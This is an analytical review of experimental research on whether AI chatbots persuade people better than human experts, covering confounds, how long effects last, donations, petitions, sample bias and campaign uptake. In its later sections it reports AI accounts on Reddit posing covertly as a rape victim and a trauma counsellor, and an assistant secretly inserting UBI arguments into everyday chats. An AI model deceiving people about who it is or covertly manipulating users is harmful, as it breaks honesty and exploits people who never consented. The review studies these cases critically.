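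The R² of 0.89 is weaker evidence than it sounds because it describes only 13 averages. Each average covers hundreds of conversations, so most of the differences between individual people cancel out and a strong pattern is much easier to find. Persuaders who make more claims also tend to write more, reply faster and cover more objections, and any of these could be what persuades people. Slowing the AI down was randomised, but it changed length, delay and the number of claims together. To isolate the effect of claims, researchers would have to vary the number of claims at random while holding length and speed constant.

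The comparison between the slowed AI and the coached debaters also fits the account poorly. The debaters' increase of 1.6 claims, or 54 percent, implies about 4.6 claims per conversation after coaching, while the slowed AI made about 12. If each extra claim added as much persuasion here as it seems to between the slowed and unlimited AI, the slowed AI should have led by about 3.6 points, but it had no lead. Either the debaters' claims were more persuasive individually, or something else was helping them. The researchers' regression gives weak evidence of the same pattern, since humans did 1.4 points better than AI at an equal number of claims once the slowed AI was included (p = 0.07).

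Evidence from other experiments is mixed. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* describes earlier work by Hackenburg's team in which an instruction to supply information was the most effective of eight strategies and beat a plain instruction by 2.3 points. Chen's team gave the same instruction to its own chatbots and found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-5's effect was 11.0 points with it and 20.4 without it.

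The same researchers also had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Use of sources, evidence and numbers had almost no association with attitude change. Suggesting a concrete action, such as contacting a representative, had the strongest association. These ratings measure how prominent evidence was rather than how many claims a chatbot made, and a chatbot may suggest action only to people who already seem convinced. But if the volume of facts were the main cause of persuasion in every setting, some sign of it should have appeared in these ratings.

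Confident language may also explain some of the AI's advantage. In the quiz experiments, Claude used more words such as "completely" and "definitely" than humans did, and Liu and colleagues found that this statistically accounted for part of its lead. In the conversations about British policy, the AI used fewer such words than the humans and was still more persuasive.

Accuracy seems to contribute little to persuasion, whatever the mechanism. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was also almost unrelated to whether persuadees thought the persuader had made things up.

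### Typing speed as skill or artefact

If most of the AI's lead over experts comes from writing faster, the experiment is arguably in part a test of typing speed. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking. To keep AI-generated text out of the human messages, the software blocked copying and pasting for everyone. The human persuaders also could not type while waiting for a reply. A professional who answers the same objections every day would normally have prepared text to paste. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that these rules may have slowed the humans down.

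On the other hand, speed is a real advantage when persuading people by text. A campaign that replaced human texters with chatbots would have no reason to slow the chatbots to 92 seconds per message, and voters would read the long replies. Speed alone isn't enough, though, because a persuader who produces 294 words in a second also needs relevant things to say, and most people could not recall enough to fill a message that long even with unlimited time.

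The results for the unlimited AI show what happens when someone uses current models in a text chat, so forecasts about text messaging should rely on them. The test with the slowed AI comes closer to showing who argues better with the same number of words, and the best humans kept up with it. Forecasts about courtrooms, meetings or phone calls should give more weight to that result, because a listener can take in speech only so fast from anyone.

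It would be useful to add a human group allowed to paste prepared answers. If its members closed most of the gap with the AI, typing speed would explain the human disadvantage; otherwise, the AI's advantage would have more to do with choosing what to say.

The earlier experiments don't show a simple relationship between length and persuasion either. In the quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans, and was more persuasive. In the timed debates, GPT-4 wrote less than its human opponents and did at least as well, although neither side persuaded many people without personal information about them.

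### The choice of topics

Researchers choose topics for practical reasons, but the choice can favour one side. For *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, an earlier version of their debate paper, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) needed topics on which participants could quickly think of arguments for both sides. They therefore excluded questions that required data or research, such as whether human activity is the main cause of climate change, and technical ones, such as whether the US Senate should keep the filibuster. They then dropped 30 of the remaining 60 candidates: the ten on which opinion was most one-sided and the 20 that survey workers found hardest to debate.

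This was sensible for a debate between strangers with four minutes to write. But it removed the topics where a model's store of facts would help most, so it probably made GPT-4's lead smaller than it would be on a random sample of political questions.

Salvi and colleagues also sorted the final 30 topics by how strongly people felt about them. GPT-4 with personal information was significantly more persuasive than a human on topics that people felt weakly or moderately about, but not on the ten where opinion was strongest. On those ten, the odds of agreement were still 64 percent higher than with a human, and the interval from −15 to 216 percent includes the overall figure of 81 percent, so the result doesn't show that strong opinions protect people from persuasion.

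Most quiz questions have right answers, and people can change an answer about trivia without giving up a value or loyalty. They may also earn more money by changing it. This makes them easier to persuade than they would be on abortion or taxes. People who took the quiz alone already got 70 percent right, so persuaders had less room to raise accuracy than to lower it. Claude led the human persuaders by 3.5 points when both argued for the right answer and by 10.3 points when both argued for the wrong one. Liu and colleagues note that the difference in room may partly explain why Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers.

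For the studies of British policy, Hackenburg and colleagues let the elite debaters vote on which ten positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and all the other groups used the same ten. This should have favoured the debaters, if anything, yet the AI had a significant lead over the human persuaders on every position, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points. Two experiments with the same kinds of persuader and the same scale could therefore have reported leads that differed by a factor of three if each had tested only one policy.

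Starting attitudes also limit how far people can move. Someone who already rates a policy at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points, however good the persuader is. The AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among persuadees at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. Two persuaders of unequal skill can therefore look similar when the policy is already popular. The AI's lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points).

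The second experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* avoided part of this problem by always having the chatbot argue against the participant's initial view, but the direction of the argument still made a large difference. After subtracting the changes in the control group, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 26 percent of opponents to support a policy but only 12 percent of supporters to oppose it. Both policies were liberal, so conservatives on the survey site may have been easier to persuade, or the models may argue better for liberal positions. Either way, testing arguments in only one direction can be a poor guide to their effect in the other.

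### Judged debates and spoken conversation

Competitive debate is usually scored by a judge's verdict, so it tests persuasion less directly than it seems to. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns, and five people rated each anonymised text. The model won 51.2 percent of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score.

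The raters gave the model higher marks than the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, and about equal marks for evidence, originality and how convincing it was. The model came close to parity even though it was much older than most of those in the policy conversations. But a rater can decide that one side argued better without changing their own opinion about the motion. Belluzzo and colleagues recorded the raters' views before and after, and these tended to shift towards the side they had chosen as the winner, whether it was the model or a human. The better arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have favoured whichever side they found themselves agreeing with.

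The debate format also removes most of what a conversation adds. A debater answers the opponent and never learns what the rater is thinking, so the model could not respond to the doubts of the rater it needed to convince. The 51.2 percent result is therefore as comparable to results from single-message experiments as to those from live conversations.

Researchers have studied spoken persuasion far less. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, lifelike AI agents held phone conversations with 4,300 people and tried to change their views on a political topic. All the agents had the same instructions, but each had a randomly assigned male-sounding or female-sounding voice. This separates the effect of the voice from that of the arguments, which is difficult with human speakers because men and women also tend to argue differently. Because the study compares AI voices only with each other, it cannot measure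 the difference between AI and human persuasion.

If throughput explains the AI's advantage, speech should help humans. At an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute, someone who spoke for half of a 14-minute call would say roughly 1,050 words, nearly four times what the coached debaters typed. An AI caller would have to slow down to about the same rate. A human voice might also convey warmth or authority that text does not, but Hackenburg and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that advantage. In earlier experiments, political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and attentive, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Neither finding concerns the speed of speech, and the results with the slowed AI suggest that experts would gain most from that speed.

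## Whether effects last and whether they change behaviour

The pooled comparisons mostly measure people's stated opinions within minutes of the persuasion attempt. Of the 12 effects that Hölbling and colleagues pooled, ten measure attitudes or ratings of a message, one measures an intention, and only the quiz result measures behaviour. They did not code how long after persuasion each experiment measured its outcome, so their average can't show whether an AI's effects last as long as a human's. They recommend studies that follow people over time.

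### Follow-ups after a few weeks

At least one of the seven pooled papers included a follow-up. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues asked participants about immigration policy again five weeks after they had talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or watched the teacher's video. On a five-point scale, the chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points and the video's from 0.349 to 0.196. A little under 60% of each effect remained, and there was still no detectable difference between the two. About a third of the participants did not take part in the follow-up.

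The share of an effect that lasts depends on the measure. When Chen and colleagues counted the people who supported reduced tuition for undocumented immigrants, both effects fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, so less than 40 percent of each remained.

Other follow-ups had no human persuader, so they show how fast an AI's effect fades but not whether a human's would fade faster. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o discussed political issues with British adults. One month later, 36 percent of the effect remained for one set of conversations and 42 percent for another. In a side test in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), people discussed social media with a chatbot that either praised social media or gave a balanced view. The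 praise moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations at first, and 0.101 (60 percent) remained three weeks later.

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after a five-minute chat about how Republicans think about environmental policy, but most of the change had gone within a week. But *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an effect on moral judgments that was no smaller after two weeks. Only about 45 people contributed to the two-week comparison, and its p-value was 0.043, so this result deserves little weight.

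The best-known evidence of a lasting effect comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The 20 percent reduction in belief was still there two months after the conversations. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversations had not covered also fell, and participants changed what they said they intended to do.

In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about this paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the screening rules in the article did not match those in the analysis code, and that the public dataset contained stray rows from a code-merging error. Costello and his co-authors sent corrected results, which they say match the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. *Science* was still evaluating them when it published the notice. The political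 scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the findings in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The immediate effect looks secure, since Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of such conversations.

It is less clear why this effect should last when opinions about policy drift back. One guess is that someone who learns that a piece of evidence is false may have no reason to believe it again, whereas people keep hearing reasons, in the news and in conversation, to return to an old view on immigration.

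### Ten months after the conversation

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people who had discussed British policy with an AI, a human or the neutral chatbot. Of the 4,055 persuadees in those three studies, 2,782 rated the same issues again 5 to 10 months after their conversations (median 10 months).

| | Immediately (pp) | At follow-up (pp, 95% interval) | Retained share |
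|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders' effect | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) | 27% |

The AI was still ahead, but its lead had shrunk to about a quarter of its original size. The humans' effect was no longer detectable, though a small effect of up to 1.9 points is still possible.

The intervals are too wide to conclude from the retained shares that AI persuasion fades more slowly. If both sides had kept 14 percent of their effects, the AI's remaining lead would be about 0.8 points, which is inside the interval for that lead. Hackenburg and colleagues claim only that the AI kept at least as large a share as the humans did. They had thought it might keep a smaller share, because long, rapid messages leave less time for counterarguments, and opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny tend not to last.

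The team did not preregister the follow-up, so it had not publicly committed to a plan before collecting the data. But it reused the statistical models it had preregistered for the immediate results, which left less room to choose a favourable analysis.

Nearly a third of the persuadees did not return, which could distort the comparison if, for example, people who resented the AI's arguments stayed away. Return rates did not differ between the AI and human groups. The AI also kept its lead when the researchers gave more weight to returning participants who resembled the missing ones, and when they calculated bounds for the bias that dropouts could cause. The people who returned don't seem to have been unusually easy to persuade, since the AI's immediate effect on them was almost the same as in the full sample.

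Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by careless answers or by people telling researchers what they wanted to hear. This is a good argument against the view that the experiments measured only politeness, but it applies only to the 1.9 points that lasted. Some of the other 11 points could still have come from people trying to be agreeable.

### How fast persuasion fades

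The simplest model of fading is exponential decay, in which an effect loses the same fraction of what is left in every month. If a share R remains after time t, the half-life h is

h = t × ln 2 / (−ln R)

If 40 percent of the effect remains after 30 days, its half-life is 30 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about 23 days. The table gives half-lives calculated this way for the follow-ups that report a usable share of the effect remaining.

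| Source | Subject | Time | AI's retained share | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | 60% | 4 weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (GPT-4o) | Political issues | 1 month | 36 to 42% | 3 weeks |
| Chen and colleagues | Immigration | 5 weeks | 57% | 6 weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (contest with experts) | British policy | 10 months | 14% | 15 weeks |

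A half-life of three weeks can't be right for the whole ten months. An effect with that half-life would keep about 40 percent of its size each month, leaving 0.4¹⁰, or about a hundredth of one percent, after ten. The AI's 12.9-point effect would have shrunk to about 0.001 points, but the effect measured at follow-up was 1.9 points. Even an effect of 0.4 points, the bottom of the interval, would mean that about 70 percent remained each month. Some persuadees returned after only five months, but steady decay with a three-week half-life would leave just 0.13 points even then.

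One explanation is that fading slows down. Suppose that 14 percent of the initial effect is permanent and the rest decays:

share left after m months = 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.30ᵐ

This curve leaves 40 percent of the effect after one month and 14 percent after ten, which matches both results. If the curve is right, most of the change from a conversation disappears within a couple of months, and a small part becomes a settled opinion. But a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit almost any two points, and nobody measured the same people at both one month and ten.

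The other explanation is that the studies differ. The ten-month study used newer models, longer conversations and different issues, and many of the people being persuaded took part in several sessions. Chen and colleagues' chatbot kept a larger share of its effect at five weeks than GPT-4o did at four, which shows that the rate of decay varies between experiments. Following up one experiment after a week, a month, three months and a year would distinguish between the two explanations.

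For anyone trying to influence a vote, how fast the effect fades in the first weeks matters most. At the rate of decay in the one-month study, a conversation a week before polling day would keep about four fifths of its effect. One three months before would keep about 6 percent if the decay stayed steady, or perhaps 16 percent if it slowed as in the formula above. A persuader could also repeat the conversation, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether this would maintain the effect or add to it. Velez and colleagues found no build-up in weekly surveys over eight weeks, but their chatbot mostly made brief remarks in conversations about something else.

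### Raising money for a charity

Campaigns and charities care about opinions mainly because they affect what people do. In their fourth study, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers ask 2,547 people by text to donate to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Another 341 people had a neutral chat instead. Afterwards, each person could give away any part of a £1 bonus.

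Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95 percent interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average.

The researchers instructed the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, using concrete facts. People who talked to it rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques in a questionnaire. The largest gap was for helping them make a specific plan to give, which the AI had not been instructed to do. The ratings may therefore reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge, so they are a poor guide to why the AI raised more.

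About four and a half months later, the same people received a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation, and the difference between them was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. The AI may still have had a small advantage, but one much smaller than the original 14.7 pence. A fading effect matters less to a charity than to a political party, because the charity keeps the first donation even if the donor's opinion later changes.

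### Signing a petition without a change of mind

Changing opinions and getting people to act seem to be partly separate skills, so the donation result can't simply be inferred from the contests over policy. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models, but no human persuaders, talk to 14,779 British adults about eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

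The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasive strategies in the second. Both estimates are imprecise because they rest on so few data points. The 95 percent interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and from about −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible.

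The results for individual strategies are more convincing. In the second experiment, telling the AI to supply facts about the issue changed attitudes most but increased signatures least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points when the AI could combine all the strategies. Groups that reported learning more also tended to change their opinions more (r = 0.87 in the first experiment), but not to sign more (r = −0.15).

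An exploratory analysis suggests why. The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A supporter can sign without changing any opinion, and may need only a reminder or to be told how easy signing is.

In the contests over British policy, the AI was told to persuade by supplying information, the approach that worked worst for getting signatures. Its lead over elite debaters is therefore a poor guide to which side would collect more signatures. The Save the Children test is the only one here that compares AI with experienced humans on a real action, and the AI clearly won it with different instructions.

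### Choosing a sponsored book

The same gap between what people choose and what they believe appears in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people who often read ebooks choose a free book from a catalogue. Software had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent of people chose one, compared with 61.2 percent with a chatbot instructed to promote them.

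The effect came mostly from active promotion rather than from conversation alone. A chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally reached only 26.8 percent. Adding a "Sponsored" label with a warning did not significantly reduce the effect of active promotion. But the experiment compared the chatbot with a search page, so it can't show whether the chatbot sells better than a good bookseller.

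The researchers then offered each person a dollar in place of the book. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign of real conviction, because people who had just given in to the chatbot should have been more likely to take the money. But the chatbot may have changed which book people picked without making them want it more. Most people in every group took the dollar, and almost everybody took the cash in a pilot that offered two dollars. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and asked again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one-seventh, in the groups where a chatbot had promoted the sponsored books.

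### Small sums and costly choices

All these actions took little money or effort, and one could reasonably object that giving away pennies is weak evidence of how people vote, invest or decide on a vaccine. The £1 in the donation test was also a bonus that people had just received from the researchers, whereas the canvassing firm's real campaign raised about £36 per donor from people's own money. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that results may differ for large or recurring donations, votes and decisions about health.

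The first petition experiment provides a little evidence on larger sums. The AI increased donations to the petition's sponsor by 8 pence on average, and by 12 pence among people with bonuses of £2 to £4. The AI still influenced donations when people had more money to give, but £4 is a small amount.

A costly decision gives people more reason to check what a persuader tells them, and usually more time to do it. Someone who decides to change a pension or make a monthly donation may talk to family and act days later, when part of the effect will have faded, and can often cancel afterwards. An experiment that offers the choice at the end of the chat removes this delay, so it probably overstates how much either an AI or a human could influence expensive decisions.

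It is harder to say whether low stakes also inflate the AI's *lead*. The canvassers faced the same people with the same £1, so low stakes alone don't favour the AI. Trust might matter more when the stakes are higher, which could help a human who can be held to a promise, or a chatbot that someone has consulted for years. The objection matters less for many campaigns, because they ask for signatures and small gifts.

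## Participant pools and persuasion outside paid studies

Most participants in the experiments described so far were adults, usually Americans, who had signed up with an online panel such as Prolific, MTurk or Lucid and were paid for each survey. They read or discussed whatever the researchers gave them, and no rival persuader argued the other side. Panel members may respond to persuasion differently from other people. Paying people for their attention also removes the step that campaigns find hardest, which is getting anyone to listen.

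Neither doubt necessarily undermines a comparison between AI and humans. If panel members are twice as easy to persuade as the general public, whether by an AI or a human, both effects double. The AI's lead in points doubles too, but the same side is still ahead. The comparison puts the wrong side ahead only if the pool or the payment helps one side much more than the other.

People who fill in surveys for money are used to reading on a screen, so they may absorb a 300-word message better than most, which would favour the AI. Payment also helps chatbots more than advertisements, because an advertisement can play before a video without the viewer's consent, while a conversation requires someone willing to take part. Payment should matter less to a comparison between an AI and a human who text the same people, unless people are more willing to reply to one than the other.

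### How panel members differ from other people

Velez and colleagues tested AI persuasion about universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, in two kinds of sample. Among participants from the Prolific panel, a single conversation moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. Among registered voters recruited by email, the shift was 0.36 standard deviations. Using the panel may therefore have inflated the effect by half or more. But the voters had also answered questions about UBI every week for months, which may have made their opinions firmer, and people were not randomly assigned to the two samples.

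Even those voters were unrepresentative. The team emailed 4.97 million people in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Of those who entered the experiment, 52 percent were registered Democrats and 16 percent Republicans, compared with 39 and 31 percent of all voters in the three states. They were also more likely to have voted in 2024 (83 percent compared with 72 percent).

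The best evidence that the AI's lead holds across different kinds of people comes from the contests with expert humans. Hackenburg and colleagues divided the people being persuaded in 14 ways, by demographics, politics and psychology, which produced 49 overlapping groups. The AI had a statistically significant lead in 45 of them, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 percentage points. The other four results don't show that humans matched the AI, since a real lead can easily fail to reach significance in a small group.

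These results make it unlikely that a different mix of ages or parties would reverse the lead. However, everyone in these groups had chosen to take part. Reweighting a sample can correct for too few Republicans, but it can't show how people who would never join a panel or discuss policy with a stranger would respond. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also point out that the human persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, so the AI might not beat a friend or doctor whom someone already trusts.

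### Voters in three countries

Elections are a harder test than most policy questions because voters usually know the candidates and have chosen a side. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish national election. In the US, the AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the AI supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him, according to AIhub. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the shifts were about 10 points.

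The size of an effect in one country is therefore a poor guide to its size in another. The gap may reflect how firmly Americans had made up their minds about Trump and Harris rather than any national difference in openness to AI. The experiments had no human persuaders, and the comparison with campaign advertisements used benchmarks from earlier research, so the experiments can't show whether the difference between AI and human persuasion varies between countries in the same way.

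In the *Peer Review File* published by *Nature*, one anonymous referee objected that someone who chooses to spend several minutes with a chatbot "may be more open to new arguments", and that distraction, cynicism or reluctance could weaken the effect in a real campaign. Another worried about dropout, because the people willing to continue might be those most receptive to AI. The manuscript they read covered only the US election and a Massachusetts ballot measure, and drew a complaint that it was too focused on the US. The Canadian and Polish experiments in the published article partly address that complaint but leave the concern about volunteers unresolved.

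Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which could bias the results in either direction. The warning may put people on guard and reduce the effect, or it may increase the effect if those who continue after it tend to enjoy changing their minds. Nature Asia (2025) notes that it is unclear whether the effects would recur in real politics.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

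Researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts post replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. They didn't pay the forum's users or tell them about the study. According to Linch, the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing minds. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

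The human benchmark was the record of ordinary users. Nobody randomly assigned posts to an AI or a human commenter, so the two may have replied to different kinds of post, at different speeds and with different amounts of effort. Most Reddit commenters are also not competing to be persuasive.

A percentile can make such a lead look larger than it is. If the average comment changes someone's mind 3 percent of the time, a user who writes ten comments has a 74 percent chance of never succeeding, so an AI with even a modest success rate would rank above most users who comment that rarely. Comparing the AI's success rate with that of skilled, prolific users on the same posts would be more informative.

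The AI accounts also lied about who they were. Linch lists one that pretended to be a rape victim, one that posed as a trauma counsellor and one that claimed to be a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The people who replied had not agreed to take part in an experiment and could not have known that these experiences were invented. Besides being unethical, the deception makes the result hard to interpret, because an invented experience may persuade readers when the argument alone would not.

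Linch argues that the deception makes the experiment more realistic, since people who use AI for harmful persuasion will lie too. That is a fair point about how dangerous such accounts could be, but it doesn't help to measure the AI's skill at persuasion. Linch also compares the result with an OpenAI test in which contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones, and takes the gap as a sign that laboratory tests underestimate AI. But ratings of arguments are a weak guide to whether they change minds, and the false identities could explain part of the gap.

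Even on Reddit, the people the AI persuaded had asked for counterarguments. The experiment therefore shows what may happen when unpaid people are already willing to consider opposing views, but not how a persuader would get the attention of people who aren't.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In the main part of their 2026 study, Velez and colleagues examined persuasion by a chatbot that people were using for other things. They built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, and gave people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the assistant secretly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income (UBI). They told it to add one or two sentences about UBI whenever a conversation about jobs, money or a similar topic offered a natural opening. Other participants used the same assistant without those instructions, and some of them had one openly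 persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

The eight weeks of hints moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as the single open conversation. On a proposal to pay every adult citizen $1,500 a month, the conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points, while the hints shifted it by 1 point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

One reason is that UBI seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to the secret persuasion had seen it mentioned. The team then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40 percent still never encountered UBI. The researchers had chosen the subject because conversations offer so many openings to raise it. Questions about everyday money and work made up 4.5 percent of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3 percent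 for immigration and 0.04 percent for abortion.

Rarity explains only part of the gap. Being in the secret persuasion group raised the chance of receiving at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations among the people the assistant reached, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The sentences about UBI had a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Fading may also have contributed to the gap, since some people had seen the argument weeks before the final survey.

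A company could instruct its chatbot to try harder to persuade users, but they would probably notice. Even with these brief hints, people were slightly more likely to say the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

The experiment is the most realistic of the AI tests described here, but it has two limits as a comparison with humans. The researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, which probably created more openings for persuasion than ordinary use would. The experiment also had no human persuader, and a colleague who brings up UBI in passing might have just as little effect.

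Phone calls could in principle reach people who never open a chatbot. In the phone experiment with about 4,300 Americans mentioned earlier, GPT-4o spoke to people for two or three minutes and on average moved their opinions about defence spending or aid to the poor in the direction it argued. But according to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), participants knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, so the result doesn't show how many strangers would stay on the line.

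### Effect per conversation times uptake

The effect of a campaign on everyone it approaches depends on uptake, the share of people who agree to talk:

shift among people approached = uptake × effect per conversation

虎嗅's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of an August 2026 feature in *Science*, reports that Yale researchers advertised on Facebook to 8,000 people, offering a dollar to discuss politics with an AI, and that 73 had a conversation of at least two rounds. The figure comes from the May 2025 version of the paper by Chen and colleagues, which reports that 8,253 people saw the advertisement, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 wrote at least two. Many of the 8,253 probably scrolled past the advertisement without reading it, rather than considering the offer and refusing it.

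Campaigns used chatbots to text voters before the 2026 midterm elections. According to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), one campaign reported that 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. The table applies an effect of 10 percentage points per conversation to each figure.

| Approach | Uptake | Shift among people approached |
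|---|---|---|
| Facebook advertisement, at least one message | 1.24% | 0.12 pp |
| Facebook advertisement, at least two messages | 0.88% | 0.09 pp |
| Campaign text, any reply | 1.7% | 0.17 pp |
| Campaign text, engaged for an hour or more | 0.17 to 0.34% | 0.02 to 0.03 pp |

These estimates are generous because they assume that everyone who replies changes their opinion as much as a paid participant. Chen and colleagues found that people who came from the advertisement engaged less with the chatbot than people on Prolific did. But once a conversation starts, people may stay longer than they have to. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) let British crowd workers leave after two turns for the same fee, yet conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

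Low uptake reduces both the AI's effect and its lead over humans. If AI and human texters both get an uptake of 0.88 percent, the AI's 4.6-point lead over elite debaters becomes 0.04 points among the people approached. If their uptakes differ, the order can reverse. The AI's effect in that contest was 12.9 points and the debaters' was 8.3, so the debaters would do better overall if at least 1.6 times as many people agreed to talk to them. None of the studies described here measures whether people are more willing to reply to a human or to an AI, so the experiments can't show which would persuade more people from the same list of phone numbers.

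A campaign can approach far more people with AI for the same money. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites almost the same figures as a sign that persuasion is now "dirt cheap", at least in theory.

The estimate depends heavily on how much of each experimental effect is assumed to survive in the real world. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts for this figure for advertisements. The median answer was 14 percent and the lowest was 1 percent. Chen and colleagues used 1 percent for advertisements and assumed 100 percent for chatbots. At 14 percent, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and it would be cheaper than the chatbot at any figure above about 2 percent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may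 have overstated the chatbot's efficacy. A chatbot probably keeps more of its effect than an advertisement because its audience has chosen to talk, but a conversation cost at least $2.39, compared with about 5 cents for an advertisement view.

### Why a win in the laboratory may be invisible in an election

Tadepalli argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a technology more persuasive than any expert, its influence should be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90 percent of it and lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Foreign operations have done no better. None of the five covert campaigns in OpenAI's first report on such uses of its models scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Tadepalli concludes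 that experiments test persuasion in "easy mode", with volunteers who have already agreed to pay attention.

Linch reaches a similar conclusion with more hesitation. Linch accepts that AI beats professionals at narrow tasks, but places AI persuasion in a broad sense, including mass appeals, relationships and deception, somewhere between the median person and the median professional. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to a limited set of experiments. Simon relies least on election results, and argues that persuading someone who is listening is much easier than getting people's attention or shifting a settled view.

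The evidence from the midterms is weaker than Tadepalli suggests. Most of the money went on advertisements, and an advertisement made with AI is little evidence of how well a chatbot argues. The election result also can't show whether the chatbot texts worked, because a shift of 0.09 or 0.17 points is too small to detect when the polling error is four points. Even a randomised trial would need about five million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.09 points in an evenly divided vote. If uptake is as low as it seems, the experiments could be right about persuasion in conversation even if election results show no visible effect.

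Positive reports from the field deserve as much caution. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns and covert operations reportedly use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. One source they cite is a Convos case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. Convos sells the technology, so it has a commercial interest in good results.

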